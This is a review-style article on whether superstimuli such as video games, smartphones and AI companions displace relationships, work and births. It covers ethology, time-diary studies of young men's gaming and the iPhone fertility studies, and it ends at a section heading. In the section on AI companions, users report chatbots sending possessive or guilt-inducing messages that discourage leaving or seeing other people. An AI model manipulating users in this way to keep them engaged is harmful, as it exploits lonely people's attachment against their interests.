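# Do AI Companions Displace Relationships, Births and Work? Evidence from Games, Social Media and Pornography

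## Superstimuli, displacement and AI companions

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an artificial stimulus that triggers a natural response more strongly than the thing the response evolved for. The term comes from twentieth-century experiments in which birds and fish responded more strongly to dummies than to real eggs, rivals and mates. Writers have since applied it to junk food, television, video games and pornography, and most recently to AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They usually predict that if an imitation of company, sex or achievement attracts people more than the original does, people may stop seeking the original.

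Researchers have looked for that loss in relationships, births and work. Relationships here include friendship, dating, sex and marriage. Researchers usually measure births by the general fertility rate, the number of live births per year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. Work means whether people have a paid job and how many hours they work. A loss in one doesn't always mean a loss in the others. A man can play games every night and keep his job, and a couple can have less sex without having fewer children.

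### From dummy eggs to television

The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen started from the observation that an animal's inborn reactions depend on only a few features of what it perceives. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these features "sign stimuli". A male stickleback defending its territory attacks a crude model fish with a red belly much harder than a lifelike model without the red. A male robin attacks a loose tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. If a reaction depends on so few cues, an experimenter can build an object that exaggerates them beyond anything found in nature.

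The standard demonstration of a superstimulus uses eggs. Some songbirds lay small, pale blue eggs dappled with grey. As the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett retells the experiment, Tinbergen offered these birds bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots, and the birds left their own eggs to sit on dummies so large that they kept sliding off. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later used the method in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he replaced real eggs with fakes, about two hundred of them decorated and others made in odd shapes and sizes. The gulls left a flat egg lying outside the nest and had little interest in square ones, but they would do almost anything to get back a big egg with rounded corners.

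Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) applies the idea to people. It argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory developed for life on the savannah some 10,000 years ago, and that people now make things that trigger those instincts more strongly than the savannah did. Animals mostly encounter superstimuli when experimenters build them, whereas humans build their own. Barrett counts "our addiction to television and video games" among the results, along with obesity and war. The blurb on the publisher's page (W. W. Norton, *Supernormal Stimuli*, 2010) extends the claim to lost relationships, asking why so many people watch *Friends* instead of going out with their own. People are arguably worse placed than the birds, because an animal that escapes from the laboratory returns to natural stimuli, while people live among artificial ones (Harvard Gazette, *Playing on our instincts*,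 2010).

The superstimulus argument combines four claims: (1) people have evolved responses to cues of company, sex and success; (2) products can exaggerate those cues; (3) people often prefer the exaggerated version; and (4) they then give up the real thing. The egg experiments support the first three claims for some birds. They are much weaker evidence for the fourth, though popular accounts don't separate it from the others. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, a review that applies the idea to internet use, says that mother birds chose the artificial eggs and abandoned their own, then turns within a few sentences to pornography and video games.

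A nesting bird can sit in only one place, so choosing the dummy means leaving the egg. But a person who prefers a game to dinner with friends has a whole week to divide up, and the hours for the game may come out of dinners, television, sleep or boredom. One imitation may replace another. Even a very strong preference for the imitation therefore doesn't show what the person gave up for it, so researchers have to measure that separately.

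The animal evidence is also less consistent than the polka-dot egg suggests. Cuckoo chicks are a textbook case of natural exaggeration because their begging calls can make foster parents bring more food. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played those calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, the parents did not feed more often and the males fed less. Another famous result, that gull chicks peck most at a red patch on the parent's bill, did not appear in Tinbergen's first data. *Tinbergen revisited* recounts that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch, and that he later adjusted the figures because he had shown the red model more often than the rest. Tinbergen himself was wary of experiments that let an animal choose between two dummies, because it often reacts to whichever one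 it sees first.

Reviewing Barrett's book in *Curb Your Darwinism*, Marshall Poe accepted her main point that some instincts fit modern life badly. But he objected that nobody has observed the ancestral environment that supposedly shaped a given human instinct, or found the wiring behind it, so explanations of this sort remain hypotheses. This objection matters less for the question of displacement, because researchers can study whether games keep young men from working by counting hours and jobs, without settling why games are attractive.

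### AI companions and engagement optimization

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. This includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which people mainly use for tasks and information, when users confide in them, as many do. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

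*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies the superstimulus idea to AI companions, predicting that they will trigger unusually strong human impulses to seek and give care. Unlike the painted plaster eggs Baerends gave to gulls, a companion responds. *Frictionless Love* (2026) describes an agent that adapts to its user's emotional, cognitive or social needs. A company can also adapt the product by testing changes on its users and keeping those that work, which is called engagement optimization when the goal is more time, more messages or more return visits. Baerends compared his eggs in a similar way, but he worked with one gull colony, while a software company can run its comparisons on millions of people every day.

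Users have described companion behaviour that would serve the goal of keeping them engaged. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman recalled that her companion ended an essay by thanking its "human partner", and that a romance began after she asked what it meant. Another said that the farewell conversation made her second-guess everything about leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that possessive messages from a chatbot may discourage a user from seeing other people. These accounts don't prove that a company tuned its product to produce such messages, because a model trained on human love stories might write them anyway. Evidence of engagement optimization would have to show what the company measured and what it changed in response.

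### One lonely gamer, three explanations

Suppose a 24-year-old man plays an online game for thirty hours a week and sees friends on two evenings a month, while men his age who don't play see friends on six. If other heavy players are similar, a survey would find that heavy players see friends less often. This correlation could have at least three explanations.

Displacement is a fall in one activity caused by another taking its time, attention or function. For example, a man with plenty of company might take up a game that fills his evenings, then turn down invitations until people stop inviting him.

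Or his friends moved away after college, and he started playing to fill his empty evenings. This is compensation, in which people who already lack company, a partner or a job turn to the medium. His loneliness came before the game, so taking the game away would leave him just as lonely and with less to do.

Alternatively, he may have been even more isolated before he started playing, and may have met people nearby through the game whom he now sees for a beer once a month. In that case, the game is a complement, meaning an activity that increases another. He still sees friends less often than other men do because he rarely saw any before.

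| Explanation | Evenings a month with friends, as a player | Evenings he would have without the game | Effect of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Compensation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Complement | 2 | 1 | +1 |

From the survey, a researcher learns only the column with the 2s and the gap between players and non-players, which is four evenings in all three rows. The dispute is entirely about the next column, which describes how the man would have lived if he had not played. Mixtures are also possible, as when a man starts playing because he is lonely and then plays so much that he stays lonely.

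Tinbergen's 1948 paper describes an animal version of compensation. The ethologist A. Seitz raised a male cichlid fish alone and found that it would court very simple models, even a silvery ball. Males raised among other fish courted live females but not imitations, however good. Tinbergen also noted that isolated captive animals with a strong sex drive respond to almost anything that offers the minimum cue, and cited a captive robin that mated with a dead companion. These animals responded because they were deprived, not because the ball or the dead robin was a supernormal stimulus. Deprivation may also explain why a lonely person becomes attached to a chatbot.

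Reports from users of AI companions fit all three patterns. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and others gave their companions time they used to spend with friends, which fits displacement. The study also suggests that displacement can happen more slowly, as a companion that is always available and asks for nothing makes the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found people whose companions supplemented or even enriched a relationship with a human partner, which is closer to complement. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community and found that in 72.1% of them the writer was single or mentioned no human partner, while 1.1% explicitly reported replacing human relationships with AI. The 72.1% figure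 fits compensation if those writers were single before they started using a chatbot, and displacement if they stopped dating afterwards. It is also an imprecise measure of how many were single, since many people with partners don't mention them in every post.

### What each kind of study can show

In a time diary, people write down what they did through the day. Because the entries must add up to 24 hours, diaries are good at showing which activities people spent less time on as they gamed more, but they cannot by themselves show that gaming caused the change.

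A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as the rollout of a mobile network, in place of random assignment. If the network reached one town three years before its neighbour for engineering reasons, a researcher can compare births in the two towns, on a scale no trial could match. Economists often treat the rollout as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes people's exposure to a product and that they assume affects the outcome only through that exposure. This assumption is the weak point, because fast internet brings dating apps, remote jobs and information about contraception as well as games and pornography.

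Surveys can reach thousands of people and ask about things that leave no other record, such as loneliness or sex, but a single survey can't show whether gaming made people lonely or lonely people turned to gaming. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show which came first. It can still mislead if something the researchers did not measure, such as depression, caused both.

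A randomized trial assigns a product by chance, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference points to the product as the cause. In one common form, the deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users give up a product for a set period. Trials usually last weeks, long enough to detect a change in mood or in time spent with friends but far too short to detect a change in marriages or births. They also change only the participants' use. Someone who quits a social network for a month still has friends who arrange parties on it, so their experience shows little about what life would be like if nobody used it.

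### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Researchers measure loneliness and well-being on different scales in different trials, so they often convert the results into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores typically spread around the average. An effect in SD is the average score of the group that had the product minus the average score of the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation.

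On a loneliness scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10, about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60 if scores follow a bell curve. If a month with a chatbot raises the average to 51, the effect is 0.1 SD, which is small. It would move a person from the middle of the original distribution to about the 54th percentile. A randomly chosen chatbot user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of 0.5 SD would be five points on this scale and would move the middle person to about the 69th percentile. Similarly, if daily minutes with friends have an SD of 60, an effect of 0.1 SD is six minutes a day.

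Small effects can matter when many people use a product. Suppose a score above 70 marks severe loneliness. If the average score is 50, about 2.3% of people score above 70. If everyone's score rises by one point, a change hardly any user would notice, that share rises to about 2.9%. Among ten million users, that is roughly 60,000 more severely lonely people.

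## Time diaries on video games and young men's working hours

American men aged 21 to 30 reported working 10.9% fewer hours a year in 2018 than in 2000, compared with 7.5% fewer for men aged 31 to 55, according to the March Current Population Survey, the government's main household survey of employment. Online gaming grew over the same period. World of Warcraft opened in 2004 and had 10 million monthly subscribers by 2010, and consoles released in 2005 and 2006 let people play each other over the internet. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) used time diaries to estimate how much of the decline in young men's hours better games could explain. Economists have argued about the answer since the first version of the paper came out in 2017.

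### Where the hours went

The diaries come from the American Time Use Survey, in which an interviewer phones one person per household and goes through the previous day activity by activity. Aguiar and colleagues left out full-time students under 25 so that men who had left a job for college would not count as having stopped working. The figures below, in hours per week for men aged 21 to 30, are from the *Online Appendix for "Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men"*.

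| Activity | 2004–07 | 2014–17 | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.5 | 36.7 | −1.7 (1.0) |
| All leisure | 61.0 | 63.3 | +2.3 (0.9) |
| Recreational computing | 3.3 | 5.9 | +2.6 (0.4) |
| of which games | 2.0 | 3.8 | +1.8 (0.3) |
| Socializing | 7.8 | 7.7 | −0.1 (0.4) |
| Television and films | 17.3 | 15.6 | −1.7 (0.5) |
| Sleep, eating and personal care above 7 hours a day | 24.3 | 25.9 | +1.6 (0.6) |
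| Other leisure | 8.3 | 8.2 | −0.1 (0.4) |

The main paper reweights the sample to match the education levels in the larger survey, which raises the later computing figure to 6.1 hours and barely changes the other figures. Recreational computing also includes social media, browsing and chatting. The survey's code for games includes cards and board games, and the paper acknowledges that the increase in gaming may have come from board games such as Scrabble.

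Time spent watching television fell about as much as paid work did, while socializing, which includes parties, dating and visits to friends, fell by six minutes a week. On average, then, the leisure that young men gave up for games in this decade was mostly television rather than company, although the standard error on socializing allows for a true loss of about 50 minutes a week or a gain of 40. Men with jobs socialized slightly more at the end of the period than at the start. Men without jobs increased their recreational computing from 5.4 to 12.0 hours a week, and by 2014–17 spent only 6.8 hours socializing. Quartz's *Young men are working a lot less* pointed out that some of the extra gaming, which the survey counts as computing, may simply be a modern way of hanging out with friends.

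It is less clear that games caused the fall in television. Aguiar and colleagues found that groups of young men who spent more time on computers gave a slightly larger share of their remaining leisure to television. They also found that men and women aged 21 to 55 watched 10.8 minutes more television on days with big sports broadcasts, such as the Olympics or the football playoffs, without cutting their computer time. But that test shows how television affects gaming within a day, and would not detect games gradually displacing television over ten years.

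### Leisure luxuries

A man who loses his job has more time to play, so a rise in gaming alongside a fall in work could mean that joblessness causes gaming, rather than the reverse. To separate these explanations, Aguiar and colleagues adapted the Engel curve, which describes how spending on a good changes as income rises. A *leisure* Engel curve describes how the time people spend on an activity changes as their total free time rises. Its slope is an elasticity, the percentage by which time spent on the activity grows when total leisure grows by 1%. An activity with an elasticity above 1 is a leisure luxury, and one below 1 is a leisure necessity.

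In their model, an activity's elasticity depends on how quickly people tire of it. A ninth hour of sleep is worth much less than the eighth, so people with more free time don't sleep much more. If a game is nearly as absorbing in its fifth hour as in its first, it will take up spare time. For the same reason, an improvement in a luxury draws people away from work more than an equal improvement in a necessity.

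Most men record no gaming on a given day, so a one-day diary is a poor measure of one man's habits. The researchers pooled 6,780 men into 281 groups by education, industry, region and period. For each activity, they regressed its share of the group's leisure on the logarithm of the group's total leisure. To get the elasticity, they divided the regression coefficient by the activity's average share and added 1. Much of the variation in free time came from the Great Recession, which hit some states and industries harder than others. The estimates are sound only if groups with more free time didn't also have an unusual taste for games.

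A young man with 1% more free time spends about 2.5% more time on recreational computing. This elasticity of 2.48 was the highest of any activity. The elasticity was 1.19 for television, 0.76 for sleep, eating and personal care, and 0.46 for socializing, though the estimate for socializing is imprecise. For women and older men, the elasticity for computing was between about 1.4 and 1.8.

With the curve in hand, the researchers could compare the growth in computing with the growth that extra free time would have produced on its own. They attributed the excess to better technology. They could not use total leisure as the yardstick, because better games might themselves have increased it. Instead they used sleep, eating and personal care, on the assumption that these were no more enjoyable in 2017 than in 2004:

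growth due to technology = growth in computing − (2.48 ÷ 0.76) × growth in sleep, eating and personal care

The final step treats a better game like a pay cut. The job pays the same as before, but each free hour a man gives up to work is now worth more to him. Economists have many estimates of how people change their hours when pay changes, so the researchers could apply those.

### A worked example

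A hypothetical man has 50 hours of leisure a week and spends 4 of them on games. Ten years later, similar men have 52 hours of leisure, 4% more, and play for 5.6 hours, 40% more. For simplicity, this example assumes that gaming time rises 2.5% for each 1% rise in total leisure, an elasticity of 2.5. The extra leisure then predicts a 10% rise in gaming, to 4.4 hours. The other 1.2 hours, or 30% of the original 4, are attributed to better games.

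Those 1.2 hours are 2.4% of his 50 hours of leisure, so better games make him want 2.4% more free time. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that people take about 1.2% less leisure for every 1% rise in the value of an hour. The improvement in games is therefore equivalent to a 2% rise in the value of his free time, and affects him as much as a 2% pay cut would. They assume, based on earlier studies, that each 1% pay cut lowers total working hours by 0.86%, counting both men who work less and those who stop working. His group's working hours therefore fall by about 1.7%, or 41 minutes in a 40-hour week.

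| Step | Simplified example | Men aged 21 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in yardstick activity | 4% | 6.7% |
| Growth in computing it predicts | 10% | 22% |
| Actual growth in computing | 40% | 60% |
| Growth due to better technology | 30% | 38% |
| Rise in the value of free time | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Fall in working hours | 1.7% | 2.2% |

The percentages in the last column are differences in logarithms. The rise in computing from 3.3 to 6.1 hours therefore appears as 60%, although the ordinary percentage increase is more than 80%.

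"Better technology" here means whatever the Engel curve leaves unexplained. If young men came to like games more, or felt less embarrassed about playing them at 25, the calculation would count that as an improvement in games. The researchers have separate evidence that the products improved, since the quality-adjusted price of computers and games fell by about 13% a year relative to other consumer prices. But that evidence can't show how much of the 38% came from better products and how much from changing taste.

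### From 3 percent to 2.2 percent

In their working paper, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) estimated that better games and recreational computing reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3.0%. The lower estimate assumes that a man can spend only what he earns, so working less lowers his standard of living. The higher one assumes that his standard of living holds up anyway, for instance because his parents support him. NBER's *Declining Work Hours and the Rise in Young Men's Gaming* gives the same range as 30 to 60 hours a year. The researchers estimated that this was 23 to 46% of the total decline in young men's hours between 2004 and 2015, and concluded that leisure technology was a significant factor but not necessarily the main one.

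Aguiar and colleagues estimate in their published paper that video games reduced young men's working hours by 2.2% (standard error 0.9), or about 50 minutes a week. The figure in an undated draft was 3.2%, or 3.0% under the published paper's assumption that living standards hold up, so the comparable estimate fell by about a quarter. Other plausible values for two of the model's parameters give reductions of 1.5% to 5.2%. The estimated reduction was about zero for older men and 0.8% for young women.

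How much of the decline the 2.2% explains depends on the survey. Paid work in the diaries fell by 4.5%, so Aguiar and colleagues say that better leisure technology explains nearly half of the decline, and nearly three quarters of the gap with older men. But the diary decline is uncertain, with a standard error more than half its size. In the larger employment survey, annual hours fell more steeply, by 140. Young men worked about 1,730 hours in 2007, so 2.2% is roughly 38 hours, little more than a quarter of that drop. In the short run, the recession mattered far more than leisure technology. Young men's hours fell by about 10% between 2007–08 and 2009–10, and the same method attributes only a tenth of that fall to better computer leisure.

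### Did games pull men out of work?

The main rival explanation is that employers wanted fewer young men. The 2017 paper counters that young men's real wages moved closely with older men's after 2000, whereas a collapse in demand for young workers should have pushed their wages down further. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the wage series includes only men who had earnings. If the worst-paid young men lost their jobs, the average for the rest could have held steady even as demand fell. The paper doesn't claim that demand was healthy, only that games had an effect beyond any change in demand.

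Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, used the same diaries and concluded that demand for labour explained the fall in young men's working hours better than games did. Labour force participation had changed similarly across ages for both men and women, although the big increase in gaming was among men under 30. He also reports the economists Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney's criticism that the working paper's conclusions depend heavily on the structure of its model. *The great video game scare of 2017*, in The Week, pointed out that young men went back to work as the economy improved, although nobody thinks games were getting worse. That is good evidence against games as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out an effect of 2%.

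A related objection, the compensation account, is that men play because they are out of work. The paper uses an Engel curve to account for this, attributing 22 of the 60 points of growth to more free time. Men with jobs also increased their recreational computing, from 3.0 to 4.9 hours a week, which unemployment can't explain.

Kimbrough tested more directly whether gaming led men to leave work. The time-use interview takes place two to five months after the last employment interview, so he could identify men who had recently left a job. If gaming had led them to leave, they should have been playing a lot. In the diaries for 2010 to 2017, employed men averaged 3.0 hours of gaming a week and men who had just left work averaged between 4.1 and 5.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Men who had dropped out of the labour force and had no recent job averaged 10.4 hours. Heavy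 gaming therefore seems to develop after men stop working.

This evidence does not rule out displacement, because the samples were small and a gaming habit that forms after a layoff can still delay the next job.

Aguiar and colleagues raise the possibility that men who have more time to play during a recession get better at games, come to like them more, and are then slower to take jobs when work returns. Gaming that began as compensation for lost work would then displace work. Researchers can't test this with the survey, because each man fills in only one diary.

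Between 2004–07 and 2012–15, young men without jobs added an average of 2.5 hours of gaming a week, according to the Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work*. But they also added 4.7 hours of job search and education, and their total leisure fell by 4.8 hours. This may be partly because the recession had added many men who wanted work to the group.

Parental support explains how men could afford to work less. In 2015, 67% of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative, up from 46% in 2000. The 2017 paper found little or no fall in the relative spending of households with young men. It also found that young men reported becoming happier during the 2000s while older men became less happy, and took this as a hint that free time had improved. Living rent-free might also have made young men happier. Kimbrough found that the growth in gaming was concentrated among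 men living with their parents. In 2004–06, young men played for about two hours a week whether or not they lived with their parents. By 2015–17, those living with their parents averaged over six hours and the others under three. Parents may be paying for the gaming, or living at home and gaming may both have lost their stigma. Kimbrough favours the second explanation, partly because men born after 1985 kept playing further into their early twenties but differed little from earlier cohorts by 25.

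Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Week noted that the share of young American men in work fell by about 10 percentage points between 2000 and 2016, while in Japan, where games are also popular, it rose slightly. If games alone kept men from working, the share should have fallen in Japan too. The published paper's possible explanation is that better leisure matters most where many workers earn barely enough to make a job worthwhile, and that strong demand for labour can hide its effect. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) fitted a model to data from OECD countries and found that falling recreation prices could explain a large fraction of the long decline in working hours. This supports the general mechanism, but it covers all recreation and provides little evidence about young men's games in particular.

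### Gaming and work since 2017

Young men's gaming time has kept rising. The Star's *How video games are shaping a generation of boys* (2025) reports that males aged 15 to 24 spend about 10 hours a week gaming, more than double the figure 15 years earlier. That group includes teenagers, who play more than men in their late twenties, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones for men aged 21 to 30.

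The latest data don't show whether young men's working hours have fallen since 2014–17. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025, men aged 20 to 24 averaged 4.70 hours a day of work and related activities (about 33 hours a week), and men aged 25 to 34 averaged 4.96 (about 35 hours a week). Both figures are below the 36.7 hours a week for men aged 21 to 30 in 2014–17, but they aren't directly comparable with it because they include full-time students and count job search as work. The government shutdown also left the survey without diaries from 30 September to 11 November.

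The same release gives more reason for concern about socializing than the earlier diaries did. Among everyone aged 15 and over, time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, while socializing fell from 41 minutes to 35. The share of people who socialized on an average day fell from 38% to 30%. These figures don't show that games replaced socializing, because the pandemic occurred during that decade and the figures combine all age groups.

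Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, adapted the economists' model to home use of ChatGPT. They found that adopters spent more time on leisure websites and no less time on productive ones, but their data do not cover paid work.

In *How NEETs spend their time*, O'Rourke (2026) studied people aged 16 to 24 who were not in work, education or training. Men in this group had 7.8 hours of leisure a day in 2021–24, up from 7.0 in 2003–06, and played games for about two hours a day more than the women did. Yet young men were no more likely than young women to be in the group (12% against 13%). Many of the women were looking after children, so the similar shares don't rule out an effect of games on men. Men in the group also spent 7.8 hours a day alone, compared with 5.6 for other young men. The survey records who was in the room, so time spent talking to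 friends over a headset counts as time alone.

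## Natural experiments on smartphones, broadband and births

The general fertility rate in the United States stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007, then fell to 54 by 2024. Birth rates fell by 70% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 47% among those aged 20 to 24, but by only 7% among women in their early thirties. Economists at first blamed the recession that began in December 2007 and expected births to recover with the economy, but births kept falling.

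Apple released the iPhone in June 2007. Many other things changed around then, so the date alone is weak evidence about its effect on births. Economists have instead looked for natural experiments in the uneven spread of mobile and broadband networks.

### The iPhone's years on AT&T

From 29 June 2007 to 10 February 2011, iPhone buyers in the United States needed a contract with AT&T. Its rivals Verizon and Sprint used an incompatible radio standard, so an iPhone was of little use where AT&T had no mobile broadband. AT&T's coverage was patchy in the countryside. It included all of South Dakota, for instance, but none of Montana.

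Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, treated this monopoly as a natural experiment. Using a coverage map from December 2010, they classed the 914 counties where AT&T reached more than 90% of residents as covered and the 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10% as uncovered. They left out the 794 counties in between. Since pregnancy lasts nine months, they took 2008 as the first year the iPhone could have affected births.

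Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0% in counties with near-universal coverage and by 13.8% in counties with little or none. The 12.2-percentage-point gap is a difference-in-differences estimate. It measures the effect of the iPhone only if births in both groups would otherwise have fallen at the same rate, which is doubtful here. In the average covered county, 66% of people lived in urban areas and the median household income was $74,000, compared with 28% and $56,300 in the average uncovered county.

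Myers and Hooper tried to make the comparison fairer in two ways. First, they used entropy balancing, which gives more weight to uncovered counties that resemble covered ones, so that the two groups match on average in the urban, Black and Hispanic shares of the population and the Republican share of the vote. An uncovered county with a sizeable town therefore counts for far more than a remote ranching county, which counts for almost nothing. Second, they adjusted the resulting estimates for unemployment, poverty, income, house prices and anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

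Their other method, synthetic difference-in-differences, chooses weights so that births in the uncovered counties moved in parallel with births in the covered counties before the iPhone could have affected them. It doesn't try to match the counties on their characteristics. They attribute any later change in the gap between the two groups to the iPhone.

The table gives the estimated effects on birth rates, averaged over 2008 to 2011. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

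| Age of mother | Entropy balancing | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0%* | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4%* | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4%* | −2.5% |

The two methods' estimates differ by about a factor of two for the youngest women. Under entropy balancing, births to young women in covered counties began to fall relative to other counties in 2006, a year before the iPhone, and the methods treat this early fall differently. Myers and Hooper consider the synthetic estimates more credible.

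To get a national figure, they removed the estimated effect from each county in proportion to its coverage and added up the births that would have occurred without the iPhone. The general fertility rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 33 to 52% of that decline, or 2.1 to 3.2 births per 1,000 women, to the iPhone.

### False launch dates and rival carriers

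A placebo test applies the same method to a case where the true effect should be zero. If an effect still appears, something other than the iPhone may explain the main result too.

Myers and Hooper first pretended that the iPhone had come out in 2003, 2004, 2005 or 2006. The synthetic method found little effect at the youngest ages, as it should. Entropy balancing did badly. For women aged 20 to 24, it showed a 3.9% fall after a pretend launch in 2006, larger than the average 3.2% fall after the real one. In five of the six age groups, its largest false effect was bigger than its estimate for the first year after the real launch.

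They then repeated the analysis with Verizon and with Sprint in place of AT&T. Neither carrier sold iPhones or Android phones until late 2009. If good mobile coverage itself lowered births, or if carriers built networks where births were about to fall, births should have fallen in 2008 and 2009 in counties that only a rival reached. Births among women under 25 didn't fall in Verizon's counties. In Sprint's counties, they fell by about 3% at ages 20 to 24 but didn't fall significantly among teenagers. The false effect at ages 20 to 24 is statistically significant and about as large as the lower iPhone estimate for the same age group. Myers and Hooper report it in an appendix, but their main text describes the results for both carriers as null.

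Verizon's counties also had significant false effects of 3 to 5% among women aged 25 to 39. Myers and Hooper therefore base their main claims on women under 25. But the 33 to 52% share of the decline includes women of all ages. They estimate that women over 30 would have had 1.4 to 1.8 more births per 1,000 in 2011 without the iPhone. These women make up about half of all women aged 15 to 44, so leaving them out lowers the iPhone's share of the decline to roughly 23 to 37%.

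One later result supports the smartphone explanation. Android phones reached both rivals, Sprint and Verizon, in the autumn of 2009, so 2011 was the first full year of births they could have affected. That year, births to women under 25 were about 8% lower in Sprint's counties but did not fall significantly in Verizon's.

### Cities, the recession and 77 counties

The demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, objects to calling the rollout a natural experiment because AT&T invested where it expected to make money, in densely populated and richer places. *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), the researchers' defence of their study in ProMarket, calls coverage "close to arbitrary". But the incomes and urban shares in their own data fit Dowd's description better.

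Weighting can correct for such differences only if enough uncovered counties resemble covered ones, and few did. After entropy balancing, the 1,399 uncovered counties carried about as much information as 77 equally weighted ones, so unusual birth rates in a few of them could shift the result. The synthetic method doesn't rely on these weights, but it matched counties using only the years from 2003 to 2007. Dowd points out that national birth rates were fairly flat then, so many counties could have matched by luck.

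Dowd also argues that the housing crash hit urban areas particularly hard, and those were the places AT&T covered. Myers told CBS News that she had run several tests for this. The estimates for women under 25 remain negative and significant under both methods after adjusting for local economic conditions. But Dowd argues that the same rise in unemployment may reduce births more in a rich city than in a poor rural county, and the adjustments treat the effect as the same in both. The tests using false launch dates can't detect this problem because those dates all come before the recession.

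The ProMarket article responds to the recession argument by noting that births kept falling after the recession ended. This is a good reason to doubt that the recession caused the whole decline since 2007, but it is much weaker support for the 2007 to 2011 estimate, which covers the years when the recession's effects were strongest.

As a better test, Dowd proposes running the same comparison on outcomes the iPhone shouldn't have changed, such as foreclosures or drug overdose deaths. If foreclosures also rose more in AT&T's counties, the recession would be the more likely explanation for the fall in births. If only births changed, she says she would find the iPhone explanation much more plausible.

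Sex, Drugs and Economics' *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026) adds that urban and rural births were following different trends anyway. Between 2007 and 2017, the total fertility rate fell by 18% in large metropolitan counties and 12% in rural ones. The post also mentions that wider access to emergency contraception for 17-year-olds in 2009 and a slowdown in Hispanic immigration may have affected urban and rural areas differently. Myers and Hooper adjust for state rules on emergency contraception and each county's Hispanic share, but not for changes in immigration.

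### How large an effect per iPhone?

In May 2011, 12.0% of women and 13.1% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone, according to a Pew survey that Myers and Hooper cite. Nearly all of these owners presumably lived in areas with AT&T coverage. Because about 86% of the population lived in those areas, ownership there was only slightly higher, at about 14% of women and 15% of men.

The two methods give estimated falls of 3.7% and 10.1% in 2011 births to women aged 20 to 24. Only 14% of women in covered areas owned an iPhone, so if an iPhone affected only its owner, the fall among owners would have to be much larger. The higher estimate would imply a 72% fall among owners (10.1% divided by 0.14), which is a larger reduction than some contraceptives achieve.

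Myers and Hooper assume instead that an iPhone affects a couple if either partner has one. If people pair up at random, 27% of couples are affected, or 1 − (0.86 × 0.85), and births among them would have to fall by 14 to 37%. The effect could also spread through friends. If enough people stay home with their phones, a party may not happen, and two people without iPhones who would have met there don't. The table extends the calculation to a hypothetical circle of five people, each with a 15% chance of owning an iPhone.

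| Who is affected | Share of women affected | Fall needed, entropy balancing | Fall needed, synthetic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who own an iPhone | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Women in couples with at least one iPhone | 27% | 14% | 37% |
| Women in a circle of five with at least one iPhone | 56% | 7% | 18% |
| All women in covered counties | 100% | 3.7% | 10.1% |

Spillovers can therefore bring the effect per person down to a believable size, but only if phones greatly changed the lives of people who didn't own them. In the third row, one iPhone among five friends has to lower births across the whole group by 7 to 18%. The calculation also understates the effect needed, because most babies born in 2011 were conceived in 2010, when fewer people had an iPhone. If ownership in 2010 was half the May 2011 level, the falls needed in the second row rise to about 26% and 72%.

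The earlier years are harder to explain. When the data end in 2009, the synthetic method still finds 4.2% fewer births at ages 20 to 24. Those babies were conceived between about spring 2007 and spring 2009. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), puts iPhone ownership at 1.6% of adults in 2008. At that rate, fewer than 4% of couples in covered areas had an iPhone, so births would have fallen by less than 4.2% even if none of those couples had children. Even if people in their early twenties were three times as likely as other adults to own an iPhone, births among couples with one would have had to fall by nearly 40% to produce the estimate.

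The phones were also limited. Dowd recalls that the first iPhone cost $499 and had no App Store, which opened in July 2008, and that Instagram launched in October 2010. An effect of a few percent by 2011 is possible, but the higher estimates, and any large effect in 2008, probably reflect something else about the places AT&T covered.

### Socializing, pornography and sex

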